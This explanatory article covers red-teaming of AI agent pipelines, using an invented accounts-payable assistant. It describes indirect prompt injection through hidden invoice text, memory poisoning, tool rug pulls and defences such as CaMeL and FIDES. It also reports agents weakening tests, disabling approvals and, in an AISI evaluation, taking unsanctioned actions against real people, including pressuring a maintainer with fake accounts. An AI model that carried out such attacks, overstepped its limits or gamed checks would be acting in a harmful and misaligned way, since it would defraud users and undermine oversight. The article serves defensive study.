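# Red-teaming AI agent pipelines that cannot be fully audited

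## Agent pipelines, static analysis and red teaming

An agent pipeline is a software system in which one or more language models trigger actions as well as producing text. The models are connected to prompts, tools, memory, add-ons and other agents. A pipeline's behaviour depends partly on what its models produce while it runs, so nobody can fully predict it by reading the pipeline beforehand. Security teams therefore also attack pipelines, with the owner's permission, to find and fix faults, a practice called red teaming. The name comes from American military exercises of the early 1960s, in which a red team represented the Soviet Union.

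### One payment, step by step

In this invented example, a mid-sized firm runs an accounts-payable assistant with two agents. The intake agent reads supplier mail, searches the firm's shared drive and keeps a memory of past dealings. The payment agent has the tool that sends money from the firm's bank account. It may pay up to 5,000 euros on its own, but a clerk has to approve larger payments.

On Monday a paper merchant emails an invoice for 3,200 euros as a PDF. A language model only turns text into more text, so other software, called the harness, has to bring it the email and act on its output. The harness combines the prompt (the firm's standing instructions), the new email, the memory notes on this merchant and a list of available tools with short descriptions into one long text. A tool is any function the model can invoke through its output. The model responds with a request to extract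 the figures from the PDF. The PDF reader is a tool and also an add-on, which means that an outside vendor wrote it, runs it on its own servers and can update it at will. The harness sends the file there and appends the reply to the text. In the next round the model requests a search of the shared drive, which finds a purchase order for the same amount. The account number on the invoice matches the one in memory.

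The intake agent then passes the payee, account number and sum to the payment agent, which has its own prompt and model. That model requests a bank transfer, and the harness compares the sum with the limit. A payment of 3,200 euros goes through without human review. The harness records the payment in memory, and that record becomes part of the model's input next month.

The model chose these steps itself, and nobody at the firm had coded their order. It might skip the search for the purchase order if a message were worded differently. Agents normally have this freedom. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification, a widely used open standard for connecting tools to models, describes tools as "model-controlled". It recommends, but does not require, that a human be able to refuse any tool call.

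*Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) defines the harness by its functions, which include controlling what the model sees, which tools it may call, where state is kept and when a run may stop. In *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness*, Gertler, Novelli and Floridi (2026) split it into eight components and distinguish standing instructions from enforced limits, which matters for the firm. Standing instructions are text the model reads, and they enforce nothing. If the prompt forbids changing bank details because of an email, the model will probably comply, but it may not. The 5,000-euro limit is code, and if the code is correct, the limit holds whatever the model outputs. They also distinguish permissions from sandboxing, the technical boundary around what a process can reach. A payment agent that can reach only the bank tool can still pay the wrong person.

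The harness also changes what a given model can do, so reviewing the model alone is not enough to assess the pipeline. Gertler and colleagues cite a benchmark of 50 programming tasks on which Claude Opus 4.5 scored 2% in one harness and 12% in another.

### The basic terms, applied to the example

*Static Program Analysis*, a set of university lecture notes by Møller and Schwartzbach, defines its subject as reasoning about the behaviour of programs without running them. For a pipeline, this means reading the prompts, configuration and permissions as well as the code. A reviewer who reads all of these at the invented firm can learn, without sending any email, that a stranger's words can get from the inbox to the payment agent and that no human sees payments of 5,000 euros or less.

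A full audit would go much further. It would show whether money would leave the firm, and who would receive it, for every email anyone could send and every possible state of the memory and the shared drive.

The firm's red team obtains written permission, a copy of the pipeline and a dummy bank account, then sends in invoices that might trick the assistant into paying the wrong party. What the team tries depends on the threat model, a statement of who the attacker is, what they can touch and what they want. In one threat model, the attacker is a stranger who knows the address of the accounts inbox, can send mail and attachments, has no password and wants 4,900 euros. In another, the attacker is inside the PDF vendor and controls everything the add-on returns. The assistant could resist the stranger well but fail at once against the attacker inside the vendor, so a test result is hard to use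 without its threat model.

The stranger might hide a line of white text on the white page of an invoice, stating that the merchant has changed banks and that the records need the new account number. A clerk would not see the line, but the PDF reader extracts it with everything else, and the harness places it in the same text as the firm's instructions. If the model follows it, the attack has worked. This is called indirect prompt injection, in which instructions in content that an agent reads, such as an email or a web page, redirect it from the user's task. The attacker doesn't need access to the assistant's input box. If the false account number only reaches the memory, the firm can still lose its money a month later, when it pays a genuine invoice.

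Gertler and colleagues locate the entry point in the part of the harness that gathers context for the model. They describe a reported vulnerability in the code editor Cursor when it is connected through MCP to a Supabase database. The agent treated text that users had submitted like commands from its operator, so a stranger could trigger database operations that only the agent was authorized to perform.

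Red teams usually report an attack success rate, which can mean either the share of attempts that succeed or the share of attacked tasks where at least one attempt succeeds. Suppose the firm's team tries ten doctored versions of each of 20 invoices, for a total of 200 attempts. Twelve attempts, spread over six of the invoices, end in a payment to the wrong account. The success rate is then 6% per attempt (12 out of 200) and 30% per attacked task (6 out of 20). The team also has to define success in advance, because a false payment request that gets no further than the clerk is different from money leaving the bank.

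After the exercise, the firm repairs the faults the team found, for example by changing the harness so that a clerk must confirm every new account number. The risk that remains, called residual risk, comes from faults nobody found, cases the repairs don't cover, and losses the firm knowingly accepts because checking every small payment would cost more than the losses. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), large AI developers' safety frameworks commonly require a residual risk analysis or a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough) once safeguards are in place, and red teaming often informs this work. Aviation and nuclear power set explicit numerical thresholds for risk, but few of these frameworks do.

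### Why a full audit fails

The oldest obstacle is a theorem in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems* (Rice, 1953) about properties of what a program computes, as opposed to how its text is written. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no general procedure can decide for every program whether it has the property.

To see why, suppose a checker could determine, for any program, whether it ever sends money to a stranger, which is the firm's worry. Take an arbitrary program A that has no access to the bank, and some input for it. Write a new program that runs A on that input and, once A finishes, sends a stranger one euro. The new program pays the stranger if and only if A finishes. The checker could therefore also determine whether an arbitrary program ever finishes on a given input, and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no procedure can do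 this.

Rice's theorem only rules out a single method that works for all programs, and Rice himself noted that special methods will exist for particular functions. A pipeline with a cap on its steps and on the length of its text always stops, so in principle somebody could try every mail up to that length. There are far too many possible mails to do this in practice, but that limit doesn't come from Rice's theorem.

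Partial analysis is also still possible, provided that it approximates. An analyser can over-approximate by treating every behaviour that the program's structure permits as possible, which avoids misses but produces false alarms. Møller and Schwartzbach point out that with the right approximations an analysis can cover all possible executions and give guarantees about them. For the firm, such an analysis could prove that no path through the harness reaches the bank tool with a sum above 5,000 euros unless a clerk has approved it. That guarantee would hold for any mail and any model output, but it would not establish whether the assistant will pay a false invoice for 4,900 euros.

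To answer that question, somebody would have to read the model, but its weights are not legible. They are numbers adjusted during training, billions of them in a large model, and none of them corresponds to a rule such as "pay only what matches an order" in the way that a line of code does. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attempts to work out what happens inside models, gives the underlying reason: "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn". By mid-2024 researchers could extract interpretable features, meaning internal patterns that correspond to recognisable concepts, from models with billions of weights. But the survey still lists incompleteness among the field's open problems, and it warns that a partial explanation can create false confidence. Researchers are still far from being able to produce a specification that an auditor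 could check the payment agent against.

An analyst of the whole pipeline therefore has to treat the model as a component that might request anything its tools allow. Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026) describe a case close to the invented one in *AgentFlow*, which maps such programs as agent dependency graphs. A research agent can search the web and hand over to a second agent, whose mail tool needs approval for every use. They explain that an analyst can determine from the source code only what is permitted, not whether the first agent will search or hand over, or whether the second will send an email.

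Even that is possible only if the analyst has the code and the code stays the same. The hypothetical firm's PDF reader runs on a vendor's machine, and the vendor can replace it at any time. The Model Context Protocol specification expressly allows a server to change which tools it offers, and it provides for notifying connected clients when the list changes. But a tool can begin to behave differently while keeping the same name and description. Gertler and colleagues describe a malicious version of this, called a rug pull, in which a tool is changed after someone has vetted it and users continue to trust it.

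Such changes are common. Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, collected the entire public MCP registry as it stood in August 2026, with 21,643 servers. Of the 8,900 that had published more than one version, 51.1% had changed their advertised description, software packages or network address. In 40.6%, at least one change was silent, meaning that every identifier stayed the same while the meaning or destination changed. Many of these changes were only rewritten descriptions, but the model picks its tools by their descriptions, so new wording can change how an agent behaves. Another 4.2% figure concerns the 370 servers that had moved their remote address to a different host under an unchanged name. Kraishan thinks most of these were routine migrations, but adds that neither the registry nor a client can distinguish a migration from a takeover. The registry does not record tool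 definitions, so its version history cannot show whether they have changed.

*MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) also found that the latest versions of the servers it followed had modified 32.5% of the original tools and removed another 22.1%. The usual remedy is to pin a version, which means fixing the installation to one release. *ProbeID* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) repeatedly sent the same inputs to 59 tools from 16 published servers over eleven weeks. Seven tools came to respond differently although the pinned versions had not changed. The sample is small and a different response need not be harmful, but pinning clearly does not guarantee that a tool will keep behaving the same way. It fixes only the code that the firm installs, so a remote service which that code calls can still change.

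Parts of an agent pipeline are created only when it runs. The harness assembles the model's input text at every step, including notes that earlier runs saved to memory. Some coding agents also edit their own tools and configuration. Gertler and colleagues imagine an agent that first loosens a test so that it accepts incomplete work, then gives a new tool write access, and finally switches off the approval requirement for that tool. Each edit might pass as a small improvement, but a reviewer who approved the original configuration would not have reviewed the system that is now running. The parts can also combine in too many ways to check individually.

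Practitioners disagree about where to focus when a pipeline cannot be fully audited. Some favour analysing the design first, because a pipeline's structure shows which harms are possible before anyone has built an attack. Others favour attacking the running system, because only a run shows what the models, tools and harness do together. A third group assumes that both methods will miss something, and so limits in advance how much damage the pipeline can do.

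## The case for analysing the design first

The case for starting with the design rests on an old argument about the limits of testing. In *Notes on Structured Programming*, Dijkstra (1969) wrote that programmers can use testing "to show the presence of bugs, but never to show their absence". His example was a circuit in his university's computer that multiplied two 27-bit integers. Each multiplication took only tens of microseconds, but trying all 2^54 of them, about 18 quadrillion, would have taken more than 10,000 years. Any feasible test covers a negligible share of the cases and can miss whole classes of critical ones. Users still need every multiplication to be right, because nobody knows in advance which few they will use.

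Dijkstra concluded that nobody can establish a mechanism's correctness while treating it as a black box, and that one has to use its internal structure. In an undated lecture, *On the reliability of programs*, he explained that someone who understands the structure can reason that if certain cases work, all the others must work too, so only those cases need testing. For well-structured software, he thought the number of tests might eventually fall to zero.

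The argument is stronger in security, because attackers look for untested inputs. Even if all 200 doctored invoices in the hypothetical exercise had failed, an attacker could still find a wording that the team had not tried. A reviewer who has checked the code that enforces the 5,000-euro limit knows that it also holds against tricks nobody has invented yet, which no amount of test mail could establish.

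Dijkstra also warned that programs become less likely to be correct as they grow. If each of N components is correct with probability p, the whole program is correct with a probability of roughly p^N, which is about 37% for 100 components at 99% each. He proposed building programs whose structure makes them easy to reason about. Nobody can yet reason about a pipeline's model in this way, so analysts examine the design of the harness, tools and permissions around it.

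### From source code to a dependency graph

AgentFlow, which Wang and colleagues presented in July 2026, automates this work for Python programs built on any of five agent frameworks, which are libraries of ready-made parts for agents. Conventional analysers follow explicit function calls, but programmers who use these frameworks often just add a tool to an agent's list, and the model's output during the run determines whether the tool is used. An analyser without support for the framework detects the list but misses the tool calls the agent could make.

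AgentFlow first searches the code for 143 constructs that have a known meaning in one of the frameworks, such as the line that creates an agent or registers a tool. It traces each name back to its definition. If an agent's tool list contains "send_email", for instance, AgentFlow finds the mail tool it refers to and any rule that a human must approve the tool's use. It then links each agent to its own parts, and then the agents to one another, either directly or through shared memory.

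The result is a graph with six types of node: agents, prompts, models, capabilities (tools and add-ons), memory states and control policies such as approval rules. A hand-drawn graph of the invented accounts-payable assistant has twelve nodes: the two agents, their two models, their two sets of standing instructions, the supplier's mail (a prompt node, because the harness places it in the model's input), the PDF reader, the drive search, the bank tool, the memory and the clerk's approval. Three kinds of edge connect the nodes.

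| Kind of edge | What it records | Edges in the accounts-payable assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Component | Which parts belong together | Each agent with its model, instructions and tools; the mail with the intake agent; the memory with both agents; the clerk's approval with the bank tool; the two agents with each other |
| Control flow | What may run next | Intake agent → PDF reader; intake agent → drive search; intake agent → payment agent; payment agent → bank tool (up to 5,000 euros); payment agent → clerk's approval → bank tool (larger sums) |
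| Data flow | Where information may travel | Instructions → each agent; mail → intake agent; intake agent ⇄ PDF reader; intake agent ⇄ drive search; intake agent ⇄ memory; intake agent → payment agent; payment agent → memory; payment agent ⇄ bank tool |

AgentFlow reports a risk when text from a prompt node can reach an agent along data-flow edges, that agent can reach a sensitive tool along control-flow edges, and it supplies the tool's arguments. The firm's pipeline meets all three conditions. Text from the supplier's mail passes through the intake agent to the payment agent. The payment agent can reach the bank tool without the clerk if the sum is small enough, and it fills in the account number and the amount. AgentFlow would therefore report this path to an analyst before anyone had written a malicious invoice.

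Taint analysis traces whether data from an untrusted source can reach a sensitive operation. On this graph, it also finds routes that a team thinking only about email might overlook. The PDF vendor's output flows to the intake agent and from there to the bank tool. The text of any file that the drive search finds does too, so anyone with write access to the shared drive could use it to attack the pipeline. A third route passes through the memory.

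The code does not show which of the permitted steps the model will choose, so a path in the graph means only that an attack is possible in principle. The model may ignore the hidden line every time. The absence of a path is much more informative, because if the graph is complete and has no path from the mail to the bank tool, no wording of a mail can create one.

AgentFlow's graphs are too incomplete to support that conclusion. It recognises only the constructs it was built to detect, and it misses some tools that programs attach at runtime or wrap in unusual code, so a clean result is evidence of safety but not proof. It also excludes finished products such as coding agents, and agents built in low-code tools.

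Wang and colleagues ran AgentFlow on 5,399 agent projects from GitHub. It found prompt-to-tool risks in 238 of them (4.4%), with 4,357 findings in total. In 129 projects the tool at the end of the path could send data outside, and in 41 it could execute commands or code. These risks are in the programs' structure. Wang and colleagues checked a sample by reading the source code, but did not attack all 238 projects to see which could be exploited.

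The median project took 14 seconds to analyse, so a firm could repeat the analysis after every change to its own code. The graph also yields an inventory of the pipeline, usually called a bill of materials, that records which agent can use what. In a comparison on 100 projects, AgentFlow recorded 1,008 links between agents and their parts or other agents. A competing tool listed 3,615 items, more than AgentFlow, but no links. From such a list, the firm would know that it has a bank tool but not whether an agent that reads strangers' mail can reach it.

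### The price in false alarms

Wang and colleagues checked 100 AgentFlow reports by hand and confirmed 73. In 25 of the other 27, the data path was real but ended in an operation they judged too harmless to count, such as a read-only database query or a restricted calculator. A better description of what each tool can do would remove many of these false alarms.

An analyser produces much more to review when it starts from every operation that might do damage. Cui (2026), in *Beyond Predefined Sinks*, took this approach with AgentSecGraph, a tool that finds operations such as running a command, writing a file or opening a network connection. It then traces backwards to see whether input from an agent might influence each operation, and looks for safeguards around it. The search is deliberately permissive, and it produced 23,866 candidate operations in 67 code repositories. A reviewer who spent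 one minute on each would need about 400 hours.

Tracing reduces the number of candidates, though not by enough. AgentSecGraph found evidence that agent-facing input might influence the operation for 9,821 candidates (41.15%), and signs of a safeguard for 12.88%. Cui illustrates why this context matters with three tools that contain the same command-execution operation, so a search for that operation alone would treat them alike. The first puts the agent's input straight into the command. The second replaces the input with a constant, so the agent has no influence. The third passes the input on but also has a list of allowed values.

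In a separate exercise, Cui reproduced 22 security-sensitive behaviours from 13 repositories under controlled conditions. One was a confirmed vulnerability and another was awaiting disclosure. The other 20 had protections or conditions of use that kept them from qualifying as vulnerabilities. Cui did not draw these 22 at random from the 23,866 candidates, so they cannot be used to estimate how many candidates are dangerous. They show that an agent's input can reach a powerful operation without anyone being able to exploit it, and that checking whether a candidate is exploitable takes far more work than producing it.

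AgentSecGraph also shows that an analysis can produce false alarms and still be incomplete. It searches broadly for operations but does not trace values through a whole program, and its method for TypeScript and JavaScript is weaker than its method for Python. The 58.85% of candidates without dependency evidence may therefore include some that an agent can influence. A firm that paid for 400 hours of review would still lack the guarantee that a true over-approximation offers.

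### Separating the plan from the data

An analyst who finds a dangerous path can also change the design to remove it. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) does this for prompt injection with a system called CaMeL. CaMeL builds on a pattern that the programmer Simon Willison described in 2023, in which one model plans and acts while a second model, without access to tools, reads untrusted content.

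*CaMeLoT* (2026), a successor to CaMeL that adds static verification, describes CaMeL's steps. A privileged model receives only the user's request, which CaMeL treats as trusted, and writes a plan in a restricted form of Python. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the plan and calls the tools. When the plan needs something from an untrusted document, the interpreter has the quarantined model extract it and stores the answer as a variable. The quarantined model cannot send instructions back to the privileged model.

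Suppose a clerk at the invented firm asks the assistant to pay a PDF invoice if it matches a purchase order. The privileged model writes the plan before any model reads the invoice: extract the supplier, account number and amount, find the order, compare the figures, and pay if they agree. A hidden line in the invoice cannot add a step, such as changing the supplier's records, because the model that reads the line does not write the plan.

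Text in the PDF can still make the quarantined model return the wrong account number. The plan would then run as written and send the money to a stranger. Willison's pattern alone does not prevent this. CaMeL therefore attaches a record, called a capability, to every value, showing where the value came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, a policy checks the tool, its arguments and their capabilities, then allows or denies the call. If the firm's policy accepts account numbers only from its supplier register, the interpreter rejects a number from the PDF.

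CaMeL provides two protections here. Separating the models prevents untrusted text from adding steps to the plan, although a value extracted from that text can still determine which of the prepared steps runs. The policy controls where each value may go. Both protections hold even for wordings that nobody has tried, provided that the interpreter works correctly and the capabilities are accurate. But the second also depends on the policy containing the right rules. If the firm had forgotten to write a rule about account numbers, CaMeL would have let the payment through.

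The original CaMeL also has limits that matter for a firm with more than one agent. At the invented firm, the intake agent's message to the payment agent contains text derived from a supplier's mail, and the payment agent might read that text as an instruction. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) extends CaMeL to systems with several agents. According to the survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), the extended design, multi-CaMeL, sends trusted instructions through one channel and data from tools through another, so that the data stays out of the receiving planner's instructions.

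Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, point out that CaMeL trusts the user's request, so an attacker can get a malicious request trusted by persuading a clerk to paste it in. They also describe leaks through side channels, which are signals other than the data itself. For example, if a secret number determines how many times a plan fetches a web page, the page's owner can learn the number by counting the visits, even though no single fetch would violate the policy.

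### Labels that follow the data

A second design from 2025, a planner called FIDES, keeps the ordinary agent loop, in which the model chooses each step after seeing the result of the last one. Costa, Köpf and colleagues built it at Microsoft and describe it in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025). Information-flow control means labelling data and using the labels to decide where the data may go.

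Each piece of data in FIDES has two labels. The integrity label is either trusted or untrusted. The confidentiality label can be a list of people who may read the data. When the system combines data, the result keeps the restrictions of every source. A text made from one trusted and one untrusted source is untrusted. If Anna, Ben and Carla may read one document, and Ben, Carla and David may read another, only Ben and Carla may read a summary of both.

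The model's whole input also has labels, so once an agent reads one untrusted email, everything it requests afterwards counts as untrusted, and a strict policy blocks every consequential action. To avoid this, FIDES takes any tool output that would lower the input's trust level, stores it in a variable, and shows the planner only the variable's name. The planner can pass the variable to another tool without reading it, or have a quarantined model extract something from it.

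Sometimes the planner has to know what the data contains to choose the next step. FIDES can then restrict the quarantined model's answer to a fixed format, such as yes or no. If the question is "does this mail contain an invoice?", the attacker can influence only one bit. That could still cause a wrong decision, but one bit cannot carry a new instruction, so a policy may accept it even if it would reject free text. Costa and colleagues left this restriction out of their benchmark tests because most of the tasks did not need it.

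FIDES checks its policy before each tool call. One rule allows a consequential call only if the choice of the call and its arguments are trusted. Another allows data to leave only if every recipient is permitted to read it. A firm can relax the first rule for individual arguments. For example, it can require a trusted recipient for a message but accept untrusted text in the body.

For confidentiality, Costa and colleagues show that the labels can enforce a property called explicit secrecy. Suppose two states of the stored data, d₁ and d₂, agree on everything public but may differ in their secrets, and g is the combined effect of a particular sequence of tool calls. Explicit secrecy requires that g(d₁) and g(d₂) also agree on everything public, so no call copies a secret into a public place.

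The definition fixes the sequence of calls, so the guarantee does not cover what an observer can learn from the agent's choice of one sequence over another. Suppose the firm's assistant asks a merchant for more time whenever the bank balance is low. The merchant can infer that the balance is low even if the message doesn't mention it. A stronger property, non-interference, would also prevent this leak. Costa and colleagues rejected it as too restrictive because it would essentially forbid any call with public effects after the agent had used a tool that may read secrets. Their guarantee also excludes timing and the size of network messages.

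### The cost in completed tasks

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 user tasks and 36 attacker goals in four simulated settings: an office workspace, travel booking, banking and the messaging service Slack. With OpenAI's GPT-4o as the model, 152 injections succeeded against an unprotected agent and 21 succeeded against FIDES without its policy checks. None succeeded against FIDES with the checks on, or against a plain agent with the same kind of checks. So the checks stop the attacks, and the hidden variables mainly affect how much useful work the agent can still do.

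The table gives the share of user tasks that each agent completed when nobody was attacking it.

| Setting | Unprotected agent | Plain agent with checks | FIDES with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

The unprotected agent completes 84% of tasks on average across the four settings, compared with 50% for FIDES. Some of that loss comes from mistakes by GPT-4o, which often confused variable names or made unnecessary calls. In the travel setting, these mistakes left FIDES well behind the unprotected agent. With o1, a stronger reasoning model at the time, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks. Both models are old by late-2026 standards, so a current model would probably lose fewer tasks to such mistakes.

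A better model cannot complete tasks that the policy forbids. Many of the banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, such as paying the bill it contains. The policy blocks these tasks for the same reason it blocks injections, which is that untrusted text would decide where money goes. Costa and colleagues count most of FIDES's failures as blocks that worked as intended.

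The invented firm would face this problem every day, since the assistant's whole job is to make payments based on documents that outsiders send. A rule that no untrusted text may influence a payment would stop every payment. The firm would need a narrower rule, for example that the account number must come from the supplier register and the sum from the purchase order, while the invoice only determines which order is due. This rule protects less than the strict one, but the assistant could still pay invoices.

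There is less evidence on how much CaMeL reduces an agent's ability to complete tasks. Tallam and Miller, who work for a security company, report second-hand that CaMeL completed 67% of AgentDojo tasks. They attribute many of the failures to a policy that treats all untrusted input as equally risky. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* describes the reduction as "comparatively modest" and likely to shrink as models become better at planning and writing code.

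Later work tries to avoid the loss by asking a person when the policy blocks a call. Prudentia, the subject of *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026), builds on FIDES and shows the planner the labels and policies, so it can look for a plan that needs fewer exceptions. Compared with an agent that asks for approval before every consequential call, agents with information-flow checks needed 1.5 to 2.6 times fewer approvals for the same rate of completed tasks, and Prudentia needed up to 2.9 times fewer. The clerk still has to spend time on approvals, and the protection depends partly on the clerk reading each request carefully. *APPA* (2026) instead lets work continue in isolated branches after a block, under rules that the policy sets.

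### Components and policies outside the guarantee

Opponents of the design-first view object that a proof about a pipeline applies to a description of it, which may not match the pipeline itself. FIDES, for instance, assumes that the model, the standing instructions and the tool descriptions are trustworthy. Kraishan found that many MCP servers silently change their descriptions or network addresses, so this assumption is hard to meet for a firm that uses outside add-ons. The labels must also be correct. FIDES uses an email's sender and recipients to infer who may read it, but someone may have shared the email more widely.

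A design's description can also miss what happens inside a tool. CaMeL and FIDES both control what passes between the model and its tools. But if one of those tools is a shell, which lets an agent run almost any command on a computer, a single permitted call may read several files and contact an outside server. *Flowsh* (2026) extends the labels into the shell and applies the policy when a command accesses a file or the network. Such work extends guarantees to more of the system, one component at a time.

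Defenders of the approach can accept all this, since the firm at least knows what to check when an assumption is explicit. They have more difficulty answering the objection that a policy may permit something harmful. *SPA* (2026), which applies information-flow control to agents that keep working across many requests, notes that richer policies can express more constraints but make security depend on each tool's policy being correct and complete. Tallam and Miller expect correctness and completeness to become difficult to achieve in organisations with hundreds of tools, where separately written rules can duplicate or contradict one another.

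Even a policy that works as intended leaves some attacks open. In the FIDES tests, the policy allowed the agent to send Slack messages without links after reading untrusted text, as long as nothing confidential leaked. AgentDojo counted some of these messages as successful attacks, but Costa and colleagues did not, because the messages broke no rule. The researchers also note that an email could instruct the quarantined model to return an empty summary. The user would then receive a blank message through a sequence of calls that the policy permits.

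At the invented firm, a dishonest merchant already in the supplier register could send an invoice for paper that never arrived. The account number matches the register, the amount matches a genuine purchase order, and the payment is below 5,000 euros. If the policy has no rule about delivery, the assistant pays the invoice even though every guarantee in the design has held.

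## The case for attacking the running system, and how an exercise is run

People who favour attacking the running system point to cases like the dishonest merchant's invoice, which someone trying to rob the firm might well have sent in the first week. Attackers deal with the assembled pipeline, including its missing rules and outdated software. The model also picks its steps during the run, so a team can only find out whether it obeys a hidden instruction in an invoice by sending the invoice.

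*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) sets out this view from the experience of Microsoft's AI red team, which had run more than 80 operations by October 2024. It describes the work as "emulating real-world attacks against end-to-end systems". Two applications built on the same model can be open to very different attacks, so a team that tests only the model may report faults that do no harm in the product and miss others that do. In one operation, the attack depended on three steps working together: the team got an application to reveal its internal functions, used hidden instructions to make it write a script that called them, and ran the script to extract private user data.

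Bullwinkel and colleagues also found that simple attacks written by hand often work as well as mathematically optimised ones, which take a lot of computing and usually require full access to the model. A red team can therefore imitate realistic attackers without access to the model's weights.

Dijkstra's objection still applies, since a hundred failed attacks don't prove that the next one will fail. Bullwinkel and colleagues accept that technical means alone cannot guarantee safety, and aim instead to make a successful attack cost more than it earns. If robbing the invented firm of 4,900 euros takes a skilled person two months, few people will bother. This reasoning weakens if a thousand firms use the same assistant, because the attacker can spend the two months once and rob them all.

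Red-teaming AI pipelines grew out of two older practices, penetration testing and fuzzing. In the early 1970s, the US military had "tiger teams" break into its own shared computers. This work developed into penetration testing, in which specialists attack a system with permission and report how far they got. Fuzzing, which means feeding a program large amounts of random or malformed input, got its name from a class project that Barton Miller set at the University of Wisconsin in 1988. His group went on to crash or hang at least a quarter of the Unix utilities it tested. AI red teams combine the human attackers of penetration testing with the large volume of inputs used in fuzzing, but the same input to a pipeline may produce a different result on the next run.

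The term "red-teaming" now covers so many activities that readers can infer little from it about what a team did. Feffer and Sinha (2024) surveyed the practice in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* and concluded that presenting it as a cure for every risk verges on "security theater". Whether an exercise is more than that depends on how the team runs it.

### Scope and rules of engagement

An exercise begins with a written agreement on what the team may attack, when, and who can stop the exercise. At the invented firm, the finance director can authorize attacks on the mailbox, the harness, the memory and the shared drive, but not on the PDF reader, which runs on the vendor's servers. The firm therefore either gets the vendor's consent or has the team attack a stand-in. The rules forbid sending mail to real suppliers and specify what the team does if it finds personal data or signs of a real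 intruder.

The agreement also defines the harms the team will try to cause. Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend working backwards from possible impacts to the paths that lead to them, because this is more likely to produce findings that matter in practice than starting from a catalogue of techniques. The firm might list four harms: money reaches the wrong account, an invoice gets paid twice, a merchant learns a competitor's prices, or the assistant stalls at the end of the month. To cause the first, an attacker has to get a false account number into the bank tool, so the team can try to insert one in the PDF, the memory, the drive or the message between the two agents.

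Testers can shorten the list by leaving out attacks that the model isn't capable of following. Bullwinkel and colleagues give the example of instructions in base64, an encoding that turns data into letters and digits. A small model that cannot decode base64 will not follow them, so testing for them wastes time. Similarly, if the firm's intake model cannot read text inside images, testers can postpone testing doctored logos until the firm changes the model.

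Microsoft's team also plays ordinary users who cause failures by accident. At the firm, these would include a merchant who mistypes an account number and one who sends the same invoice twice.

### Who can write where

Any text that reaches a model might redirect it, so a pipeline's threat model should list the channels each attacker can write to. The firm's list might look like this.

| Attacker | Can write directly to | Can reach through the agents |
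|---|---|---|
| Stranger who knows the inbox address | Mail and attachments | Memory; messages to the payment agent |
| Merchant in the supplier register | Mail and attachments, including replies in existing threads | The same, including the notes on its own past dealings |
| Employee without payment rights | Files on the shared drive | Memory; messages to the payment agent |
| Someone inside the PDF vendor | Everything the reader returns, and its tool description | Memory; messages to the payment agent |

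The right-hand column is easy to overlook. An access-control list for the memory would show only the agents, but the intake agent writes notes there after reading strangers' mail, so strangers can influence what the memory contains.

The threat model also records what the attacker knows and sees. A merchant who receives the assistant's replies can use them to revise the next attempt, while a stranger may get no reply at all. The firm may give its red team the standing instructions, which saves the days a real attacker would spend guessing at them. The team then has to mention this in its results, because it makes the attacks easier than they would be for an outsider.

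### Tools, permissions and memory

Next, the team lists everything the pipeline can access. A bill of materials from an analyser such as AgentFlow is a good start, but the code may not show what a tool's credentials allow on the service it connects to. Suppose the harness gives the payment agent a single banking function, for making transfers. The access token behind that function might also let its holder add payees and read statements. The model cannot request these operations through the tool, but anyone who steals the token could carry them out. The team also notes who can write to the pipeline's memory, which agents read it, how long entries last and whether a person ever reviews them.

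Ordinary software also belongs on the list. In one of Microsoft's cases, a video-processing application used an outdated version of FFmpeg, a common media library. An attacker could upload a crafted video file that made the server send requests to internal systems. This type of fault, called server-side request forgery, has long been known. The product's developers updated the library and moved it into an isolated environment without network access. A test of the language model alone would have missed the fault. The firm's assistant also depends on ordinary software, such as the mail server and the code that unpacks attachments.

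### A faithful copy

The team attacks a copy of the pipeline, so that a successful attack does no real harm. The copy runs the same versions of the harness, prompts and models as the original. Its memory and shared drive contain records of invented suppliers with a plausible history. A simulated bank keeps a ledger, rejects invalid account numbers as the real bank would, and includes an account that belongs to the "attacker".

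The team also plants secrets, which are pieces of false data that should not appear anywhere else. For instance, it might store a paper price of 41.37 euros in a single file on the drive. If that number turns up in a reply to another merchant, the team knows that the assistant leaked it and which file it came from.

Some parts of the pipeline are hard to copy. If the vendor doesn't offer a test version of the PDF reader, for example, the team has to replay recorded responses. This stand-in won't have the faults that the vendor's software may have, so the team has to list the reader as untested.

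### Containing the exercise itself

A red team deliberately provokes harmful behaviour, often with capable agents, so it must ensure that nothing the agents do can affect anyone outside the exercise. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, had an incident of this kind in July 2026.

According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute was testing seven models on a set of cybersecurity challenges in simulated networks. It had deliberately left internet access on so that the agents could download tools as a human attacker would, and it had switched off the developers' misuse filters. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident*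 (2026) reports that nine of 43 Mythos 5 runs were affected. In the most serious of these runs, the agent submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

The agents used a connection that AISI had given them, so none had broken out of the sandbox. The behaviour began on 25 July. AISI's general security monitoring flagged unusual traffic on 28 July, and staff stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. Nobody had set up a monitor for the evaluation itself or told the agents to leave real people alone, an instruction that had not seemed necessary with earlier models. In some runs, a misconfigured prompt also made the task appear unsolvable by permitted means, but agents misbehaved in some correctly configured runs too.

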